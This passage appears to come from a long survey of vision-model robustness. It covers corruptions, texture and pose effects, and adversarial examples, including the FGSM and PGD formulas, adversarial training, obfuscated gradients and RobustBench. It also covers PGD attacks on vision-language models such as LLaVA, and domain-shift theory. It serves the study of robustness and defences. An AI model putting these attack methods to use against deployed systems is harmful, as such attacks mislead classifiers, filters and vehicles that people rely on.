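The team suspects that the weakness to spatial edits comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches before processing it. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size in the CLIP family. The transformers were more robust to all nine edits tested, including glass blur and elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the image. This gives some reason to doubt the team's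 explanation, because the convolutional networks should have done better if patches were the main problem.

Liu and colleagues measured this without labels. A model of this type turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to classify it. They applied an edit to an image at several strengths and calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings. A radius of 0 means the edit has no effect on the embedding, and the maximum of 1 means the embeddings are spread evenly in every direction. The average accuracy on edited images was roughly a linear function of this radius. After fitting the line on some labelled images, a developer could use the radius to estimate the loss of accuracy on unlabelled ones. In the same study, glass blur reduced the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

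Object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it, can lose much more accuracy. Pathak and colleagues pixelated the photographs in COCO, a standard detection dataset, by shrinking each one and enlarging it again. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which measures both how well they name objects and how well they place the boxes.

| Detector | Clean images | Pixelated images | Share of score kept |
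|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 62.0 | 52.8 | 85% |
| GLIP-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| GLEE-Lite | 55.0 | 28.4 | 52% |
| YOLO-World XL | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% |

Detectors built on similar vision networks kept similar shares of their scores, even when the rest of the design differed. Pixelation lowered scores less for large objects than for small ones, and scores fell little when there were only one or two objects to find. A test set full of large, isolated objects can therefore make a detector look more robust than it would be on a busy street.

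### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which features of an image a model uses, which corruptions don't show. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture came from different objects, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin.

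These images have no single right answer, so the experiment measures a preference. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the outline, divided by the number that match either the outline or the surface. People had a shape bias of about 96%. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, had a shape bias of about 22%, so it usually answered "elephant" based on the skin.

The team then trained the same network on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Surface patterns no longer predicted the class in these images, and the network's shape bias rose to about 81%. ResNet-50's design evidently allows it to use outlines. It had relied mostly on texture after training on ordinary ImageNet photographs because texture was enough to classify them.

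The measure excludes answers that match neither object, so a network could have a high shape bias and still name few of the objects. A preference for texture in contradictory images also doesn't prove that the network cannot use shape in ordinary ones, where the two cues agree. The 22% figure describes a network trained only on ImageNet and should not be applied to the general-purpose models of 2026.

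### Background

Cutting an animal out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background keeps its pose and viewpoint but introduces other differences, such as hard edges and mismatched light. In *Noise or Signal*, Kai Xiao and colleagues (2020) controlled for these differences by pasting foregrounds from ImageNet photographs onto two sets of backgrounds. One set came from other photographs of the same class, and the other came from photographs of random classes. Both sets of edited images had the same flaws, so a difference in accuracy between them had to come from what the background showed.

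The classifiers were less accurate with random backgrounds. They also identified the class more often than chance when given only the background. Choosing the most misleading background for each object could make a model misclassify up to about 88% of the foregrounds it otherwise got right. That figure is a worst case, so it is little guide to how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error. More accurate models tended to rely less on the background.

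Pasting an object into a scene can also change how a detector labels the other objects there. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos copied an object, such as an elephant, from one photograph into another and moved it around the scene. Object detectors sometimes missed the elephant or labeled it differently depending on its position. Adding it also changed the labels of other objects some distance away, even though their pixels had not changed. The study shows that this interference happens but does not estimate how common it is.

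### Pose

Rotating an object in a photograph is harder than blurring the photograph, because the photograph does not show the object's other sides. Researchers therefore render three-dimensional models. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered objects that the networks of the time easily recognised in their usual poses, and found that the networks misclassified 97% of possible poses.

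Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the test with 38 newer networks. They rendered 17 objects, including a tank, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, in front of two fitting backgrounds and a plain grey one, and rotated each object about one of three axes. The baseline was each object within 10 degrees of upright. They chose only objects that ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time in that position, which ensured that failures at other angles were due to the pose. However, 17 hand-picked objects are a narrow sample of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

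Every network lost accuracy on unusual poses, by 29.5 points on average and 45.5 at most. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on 300 million images, lost 14.5 points. Some of its mistakes were excusable, such as naming the wrong kind of shark when the hammer-shaped head was out of view, but it also made inexcusable ones, such as calling a tank at 90 degrees a shield and mistaking a cannon for a harp or a guillotine.

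The renderings also showed how pose and background interact. Abbas and Deny rotated either the object alone, in front of an upright background, or the whole picture. Most of the weaker networks did better with the upright background, presumably because they recognised the scene. The best networks did better when the background turned with the object, and they were the only ones to improve when the natural backgrounds were replaced with grey. Abbas and Deny infer that the mismatch between a tilted object and a level scene reduced these networks' accuracy.

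Changing one thing at a time leaves open what happens when several things change together. The team rotated objects about all three axes and also changed their size. Accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with upright objects. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result well:

P(right after both changes) = P(right after rotation) × P(right after rescaling).

If the accuracies multiply, a network that is right 70% of the time after rotation and 80% after rescaling should be right 56% of the time after both. If this rule held more widely, researchers could forecast accuracy under combined changes from single-factor tests. Small losses would also compound quickly, since five changes that each left 90% accuracy would together leave 59%. However, the evidence for the rule comes from rendered objects on plain grey, and the background results show that some factors do not act independently.

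The losses were much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from videos that people filmed while walking around common objects. The networks averaged 5.2 points lower on these than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same ten classes, but four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. People walking around a chair rarely film it from underneath, so the videos probably contain few of the extreme poses that caused the most trouble in the renderings. The videos therefore give a better idea of the loss from ordinary changes of viewpoint.

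Current models have not fully overcome their difficulty with orientation. Saxena and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on MMBench, and the models scored an average of 10.3 points lower when the pictures were upside down. This result is only roughly comparable with those from the earlier renderings, because the flip also turns any writing in the picture upside down and can change the answers to questions about position.

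### Scoring the same image before and after

If an edit makes a model lose ten correct answers and gain ten others, its accuracy stays the same, so an average can hide much of the edit's effect. Researchers can see these changes by comparing the model's answers on the original and edited versions of each image. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) sorts these pairs into five groups. The invented counts below are for two edits applied to the same 1,000 images.

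| Answer before and after the edit | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 775 | 680 |
| Right, then wrong | 25 | 120 |
| Wrong, then right | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong both times, same answer | 150 | 60 |
| Wrong both times, different answer | 45 | 40 |
| **Accuracy before** | 80% | 80% |
| **Accuracy after** | 78% | 78% |
| **Images whose answer changed** | 75 | 260 |

Both edits reduce accuracy by two points, because the drop is the second row minus the third. But edit B turns 120 correct answers wrong, compared with 25 for edit A. Someone who saw only the accuracies before and after an edit could not tell these cases apart. With 800 right answers before and 780 after, between 580 and 780 images could have been right both times, so the edit could have turned as few as 20 or as many as 220 correct answers wrong.

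Losses and gains also cancel out in real results. Saxena and colleagues also used MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with ten possible answers each. They applied histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness levels in a picture. On average, models lost 2.7% of the 532 questions and gained 2.6%, or about 14 answers in each direction, for a net loss of 0.1%. Automatic contrast adjustment, a gentler edit, changed far fewer answers (0.3% lost and 0.6% gained), so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the flips. The models got only 31% to 42% of these questions right on clean images, so many of the flipped answers may have been guesses, which can easily change when the picture does.

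On MMBench, where models were usually right, most of the answers that changed became wrong. Turning the pictures upside down changed 12.4% of the answers from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right. The average loss in accuracy was therefore a fair summary of the damage.

An edit can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Many systems act on an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and send the rest to a person. If an edit lowers the confidence in a correct answer from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same but the system may stop accepting the answer. Sui and colleagues compared the probabilities that 13 vision-language models assigned to every answer option before and after an edit. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy but made the probabilities less reliable, with weaker support for right answers or more confidence in wrong ones. The 849 questions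 were selected from a pool of 4,000 partly because small models' answers to them varied under corruption, so the results don't show how common the effect is among ordinary questions.

### Do edited images predict natural shifts?

The main objection to all these experiments is that edited images, such as a cat with elephant skin, may be unlike anything a system processes in use. A model could fail on these images but work well on every real photograph, or handle all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C but fail on photographs from a new country. Taori and colleagues compared 204 classifiers and found that robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on new photographs, which supports the objection.

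Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better choice of corruptions would help. They started with 40 candidates and measured how far each pair overlapped. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one also protects it against the other. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40% of its accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 80%, and one trained on noise keeps 60%. Training on noise then gives half as much protection against blur as training on blur does. The overlap score is the average of this fraction and the corresponding fraction for training on blur and testing on noise.

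The team grouped the corruptions by overlap into six categories, including blurs, spatial changes, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then built thousands of small benchmarks from different mixtures of these categories. For each benchmark, they calculated the accuracy losses of 21 models and correlated them with the same models' losses on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

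| Synthetic benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 6 | 0.67 |
| One from each of six categories | 6 | 0.72 |
| Two from each of six categories | 12 | 0.74 |
| Three from each of six categories | 18 | 0.75 |

Covering more categories of corruption improved the prediction even when the number of corruptions stayed the same, and balancing the categories evenly also helped. ImageNet-C and a related benchmark of small frame-by-frame changes had average correlations of 0.70 and 0.65, so choosing corruptions carefully was only modestly better. On ImageNetV2, the existing benchmarks did better than the largest new mixtures, with correlations of 0.86 or more against 0.79.

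These correlations look much stronger than the one Taori and colleagues found, but Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness. With the plain drop, models that are simply more accurate can look robust on both synthetic and natural tests. Synthetic tests may therefore help identify good models, but they add less to what the ordinary benchmark score already shows.

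Two studies from 2026 test the connection more directly. In one, Pathak and colleagues compared how a detector represents synthetic noise with how it represents real driving photographs. Cloudy and overcast scenes formed separate clusters, as did images with simulated air turbulence. Snow and rain changed the representation as little as motion blur did. The team had tuned the synthetic noise to produce this match, so the resemblance alone proves little. A training method based on their synthetic experiments also improved detection on real street scenes, faces and drone photographs, which is more persuasive.

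Wei and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether edits can identify which individual images classifiers will get wrong after a physical change. They used ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen or paper prints, under many combinations of lighting and camera settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images it originally got right by how much probability the correct class kept, on average, under 18 synthetic corruptions. They then checked the 20% of images ranked most at risk.

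| Share of real failures found in the riskiest fifth | Screen photographs | Print photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Ranked by confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Expected from random choice | 20% | 20% |

These figures are for the milder physical conditions. Swapping corruption scores between images of the same class made the ranking little better than chance, so the scores must reflect something about each particular image. For the most extreme print photographs, even the correct scores were barely better than chance (0.51, where 0.5 is chance). A developer could use the corruptions, which are easy to apply, to decide which images to test first with a real camera, as long as the real conditions are not too severe.

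## Searching for the worst-case image

ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions to every model. An attacker can cause more errors by tailoring the change to one model and one image. The result, called an adversarial example, often looks the same as the original to people. Ordinary classifiers have almost no defence. A network that classifies three quarters of ImageNet images correctly can fall to zero accuracy when each image is given its own worst-case change. It is less clear how well this result predicts accuracy for a camera at a new site or a car in fog.

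### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the natural assumption that a network gives the same answer to two images that look the same. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel value of x + r still between 0 and 1. Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact minimum is hard to find, so the team used an optimisation program to approximate it. For every image they tried, they found a misclassified copy that people could hardly tell from the original. The networks included AlexNet, which labelled one set of altered photographs "ostrich" without exception.

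Random noise reduced accuracy far less than tailored changes did. On handwritten digits, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought a small network's accuracy to 0%. Noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Every image therefore has misclassified copies close to it, but few of the possible changes produce one, which explains why nobody had found them by testing with noise.

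Networks that were not used in the search also misclassified some of the altered digits. One small network misclassified 20% of the images designed to fool a slightly larger one, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise. Because different networks share these errors, overfitting by a single network cannot explain them.

### How the search works

Researchers now usually fix the size of the change and look for the one that does the most harm. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, give the standard statement of the problem:

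δ* = arg max L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

L is the training loss, which rises smoothly as the probability of the correct class y falls. The subscript p specifies how to measure the size of δ. The most common choice is p = ∞, which means no colour value may change by more than ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255.

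Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a quick approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value in the image, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The method moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

This takes only one gradient calculation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites top-1 error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet images altered this way, for limits from 2/255 to 32/255. The error hardly grew as the limit rose sixteenfold, probably because a gradient calculated at the original image poorly predicts the effect of larger changes.

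Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a colour value has moved more than ε from the original, the operation Π resets it to the nearest permitted value. Most later attacks build on this procedure.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A change δ alters its output by Σ wᵢδᵢ. The largest increase comes from setting each δᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

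change in output = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · n · m,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a limit of 1/255, the output moves by

(1/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9,

although no pixel visibly changes. If the output is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, a change of 5.9 can take the classifier from 95% confidence to about 5%.

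Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the output typically changes by ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. The tailored change has nearly 400 times as large an effect on the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear classifier. Their one-step method treats the network as linear around the image, so its success supports the idea. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose output is made of linear pieces joined together, and found that the original and altered images lie on different pieces. The attack direction also crossed more joins than a random direction did. The paper treats these findings as a refutation, and they do rule out the literal claim that a network is linear between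 the two images. However, a line with many slight bends can still rise steadily, so small changes could add up much as they do in a linear classifier.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

The linear argument shows how a small change can have a large effect, but not why training would give weight to patterns so easily disturbed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns really do help to predict the label. They define a feature φ as any number calculated from an image, and code two classes as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

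E[y · φ(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the most harmful permitted change:

E[min over δ of y · φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose the product y · φ(x) of an image's label y (+1 or −1) and a feature φ(x) averages 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on any image. Under attack it averages −0.2, so a feature that helps on ordinary images now predicts the wrong class on average. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

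The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10. For example, the researchers would alter a picture of a dog invisibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on the unaltered test images.

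In one version, a fixed rule set each new label, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would then call real dogs cats. The new network could have learned to recognise real cats only from the invisible changes, so similar patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can also arise in other ways. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed examples that teach a new network nothing useful about real images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such cases adversarial bugs and treat them as blind spots of one trained network. To detect these bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether the altered image also changed the copies' answers. On CIFAR-10,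 weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the copies shared.

Bugs were also much more fragile than ordinary adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not its copies, then applied slight random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. The attacked network returned to the correct label for about 86% of them, compared with under 5% of ordinary ones.

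A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They built a training set meant to contain only robust features and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a limit of 8/255, the network classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly on adversarial examples. They found that the training set still contained non-robust features.

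Others dispute what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small details that occur together with visible, meaningful ones, so they are less strange than they look. Despite these objections, the mislabelling experiment is still good evidence that networks can learn from predictive patterns invisible to people, but it is unclear how many attacks depend on such patterns.

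### Adversarial training and its cost

The most successful defence is to train the network on attacked images. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that give the lowest average loss after the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

In practice, a program attacks the current network on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) says that, as a rough rule, this multiplies ordinary training time by the number of attack steps.

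In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean digits and digits altered by the one-step method. The error on digits altered this way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. The error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

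Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy on photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with published results for the same designs after ordinary training. The robust models scored 8.5 points lower on average, and only one did better than its counterpart, by 0.39 points. Part of the difference could come from other changes in training, but *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three networks both ways and found a similar loss, about a tenth of their standard accuracy.

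Ilyas and colleagues' account could explain this loss of accuracy, since adversarial training stops a network from using cues that are fragile but do predict the label. The remaining cues are not necessarily the ones people use, and robust networks may not even agree on them. Klabunde and colleagues found that networks trained against stronger attacks agreed less often on ordinary images. Less accurate networks can be expected to disagree somewhat, but these disagreed much more than their differences in accuracy required.

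### Defences that only looked robust

A successful attack shows that the model fails on that image, but when an attack does not succeed, a better one still might. Attacks therefore give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still gets right under attack.

Many published defences scored well only because the attacks on them were weak. Gradient-based attacks need a gradient that points towards higher loss. A defence can block them by making the gradient zero or random, for example by rounding pixel values, even though the images that fool the model still exist. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this problem obfuscated gradients in 2018. They examined nine recent defences, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and defeated most of those seven with attacks designed for each defence, for instance by replacing a step that had no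 usable gradient with a smooth approximation.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues responded with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests all models in the same way. Its standard tool, AutoAttack, combines four attacks (listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, without needing gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail.

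The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run their own optimisation at test time. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, which sometimes lower a score considerably. One defence scored 71.3% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.2% when testers added attacks built on the network it was derived from. Four other defences on the leaderboard, published in 2019 or 2020, have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%, although they classify about 90% of unaltered images correctly.

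On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255. The first three rows below come from RobustBench's table. The last comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose model was trained on a very large web collection as well as ImageNet.

| Model | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | 64.0% | 35.0% |
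| Swin-L, adversarial training (2023), highest in the table | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ViT-g, adversarial training with web images (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

These figures are old for a fast-moving field. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. Bunzel gives the top ImageNet score as 62.1%, for a different version of Swin-L, but that score is under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench lists the same model at 58.9%, apparently because a tailored attack fooled it more often.

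### Objects and vision-language models

An attacker who puts a sticker on a real object can't control individual pixels in the camera's image. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers search for one that raises the loss on average over many of these conditions. But they can make it as visible as they like. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) mentions printed stickers by Tom Brown and colleagues that fool a classifier. These attacks show that adversarial examples can be physical as well as digital, although success with a few objects does not establish how reliably they work elsewhere.

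A recent attack on depth estimation exploits a weakness that also causes errors without an attacker. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi misled systems that judge distance with two side-by-side cameras. Such a system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. A larger shift means a nearer object. Stripes make it easy to match the wrong points. If an object 30 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, a match that is off by one stripe puts the object at 20 metres (a 30-pixel shift) or 60 metres (a 10-pixel shift).

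Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and developed defences against it. An ordinary striped fence can cause the same kind of error, so the finding matters for safety even without an attacker. However, the finding concerns estimating distance, not identifying objects, and the university does not report how often such errors occur on roads.

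Vision-language models are vulnerable too, because an attacker can follow the gradient from the text answer back to the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used projected gradient descent to alter images that two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, were asked questions about. Both models lost accuracy, but Llama, which was less accurate to begin with, lost less, especially under stronger attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests the usual defence, adversarial training, by giving LLaVA an image component trained this way and attacking it on captioning and question answering. Both studies use models well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so their results don't measure how robust those systems are.

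### What this implies for ordinary conditions

When a model gives different answers for two pictures that look identical to people, its answer must depend on something that people ignore. If this happens near almost every image, it is strong evidence that the model's categories differ from ours, even if they agree on every photograph in a benchmark. Adversarial training reduces the problem but does not remove the difference. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found that robust models also categorise some images quite differently from people.

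The worst case is still a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use. An image counts as a failure in the search if even one permitted change fools the model, however rare that change is. In the linear example, a classifier that is 95% confident changes its answer once the output moves by about 2.9. The tailored change moves it by 5.9, but a random change of the same size typically moves it by 0.015, nearly 200 times less than needed. If every image were like this one, the classifier would score 0% under attack and practically 100% under random noise. Rain, distance and a cheap lens change images without using the model's gradient, so their effects could fall anywhere between these extremes.

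High robust accuracy does not guarantee good results in ordinary conditions. Adversarial training protects against changes up to a small limit, whereas fog or a new viewpoint can change most pixels by far more. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the corruptions in that dataset. On newly collected photographs, Taori and colleagues found almost no link between resistance to attacks and effective robustness.

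Worst-case accuracy is the right measure when someone has a reason to cause errors, as with a filter that blocks banned images. Uploaders can keep altering a picture until one version gets through, so the filter's accuracy on ordinary uploads would greatly overstate its protection. Nobody designs images to fool a wildlife camera, so labelled photographs from a new site would give a much better estimate of its error rate there than any attack.

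## What theory predicts, and whether a drop can be foreseen

People often have to choose a model for a new site before anyone has labelled photographs from it. They usually have labelled images from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new. Theorists have studied what one can prove from these images about the model's error rate at the new site, and other researchers have developed ways to estimate it. The proofs rarely give a useful number for photographs. The estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true rate, but sometimes they are badly wrong without warning.

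### A bound on the new error

The best-known result, for tasks with two classes, comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, and f the one it did produce. As before, P is the old distribution of images and Q the new one. Then

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term is the error on the old distribution, and the second, ½ d(P, Q), is half the divergence between the two distributions. This second term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on old images and how often they disagree on new ones. Measuring it takes no labels, because disagreement depends only on the classifiers' predictions.

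The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in H can achieve. If two hospitals label the same scans differently, no classifier is accurate at both, so λ is large and accuracy at one hospital is a poor predictor of accuracy at the other.

To prove the bound, let g be the best joint classifier. On new images, f's error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with g plus g's error rate. The disagreement rate differs between old and new images by at most ½ d(P, Q). On old images, f and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound. With an old error of 5%, a largest gap of 10 points and a λ of 4%, the new error is at most 19%.

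Real photographs rarely give numbers this small. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, although a user cares about only one classifier. Suppose H contains a classifier that perfectly separates day from night photographs and another that labels every photograph "day". The two agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

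Estimating the divergence from a sample adds another term,

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The quantity v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible H is: it is the largest number of images that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With 50,000 images and a v of only 1,000, this term is about 2.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Finally, nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new setting.

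Miller and colleagues add that a bound of this kind can make new accuracy predictable only by showing that it is close to the old accuracy. In their experiments, the new accuracy was often far lower than the old but still highly predictable.

### Why accuracies fall on a line

The predictable relationship was a straight line on probit axes. The probit of an accuracy p is the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 90% has 1.28 and 95% has 1.64.

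To explain the line, Miller and colleagues imagined two classes of image as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The clouds have centres at μ and −μ and the same spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

probit(accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Under the shift, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so its effect on accuracy nearly vanishes. This leaves

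probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(old accuracy).

The constant α/γ is the same for every classifier, so they all lie on one line. If it is 0.7, 90% accuracy falls to 81.5% (0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90, the probit of 81.5%), and 95% falls to 87.5%. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in a simulation.

This line always passes through 50% on both axes, which doesn't match ImageNetV2. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a slope close to 1 (0.946) and an intercept of −0.309 there. An earlier model by Recht and colleagues allows an intercept. In that model, each classifier has a skill s and each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The probit of accuracy is then (s − m)/√(1 + v). A new test whose images are harder on average but equally varied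 in difficulty lowers every classifier's probit by the same amount, which is roughly what happened on ImageNetV2.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from the similarity of the models and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. If two models with 60% and 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 12% of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this figure was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for three quarters of the pairs, because better models correctly classify most of the images that weaker ones do.

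Suppose three models follow this order perfectly. The table shows the old test, an invented new test that resembles it, and a very different test that Mania and Sra use as a counterexample.

| | Old test | Similar new test | Very different new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the better two right | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Only the best right | 10% | 9% | 0% |
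| None right | 20% | 29% | 10% |
| **Accuracy of the three models** | 60, 70, 80% | 50, 62, 71% | 50, 90, 90% |

On the similar test, the middle model is 1.5 points from the line through the other two. On the very different test, it is 20 points away because one group of images has become four times as common. Mania and Sra prove that models stay near a line if they are ordered and no such group grows or shrinks too much. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, no group shrank by more than about 31% or grew by more than about 38%, with an extra allowance of less than a point. Under these limits, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line. If the models' mistakes were independent, it could be 16 points off under the same limits. The proof assumes that the models are similar, and Mania and Sra do not know why they are.

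### Which assumptions fail when the line breaks

Miller and colleagues' account requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that hurts some far more than others. Extra training data can give a model information about the shift and so raise its accuracy under that shift above what the line predicts.

Their account also requires the clouds to keep their shape. Ordinary Gaussian noise spreads them equally in every direction, whereas real images vary much more in some directions than in others. This may be why CIFAR-10 accuracies fitted a line poorly under this noise (R² = 0.44). Miller and colleagues tested the idea with noise that varied in the same directions as the images, and R² rose to 0.93. This is good support for one part of the theory, but they could not say what the real shifts that produce a clear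 line have in common.

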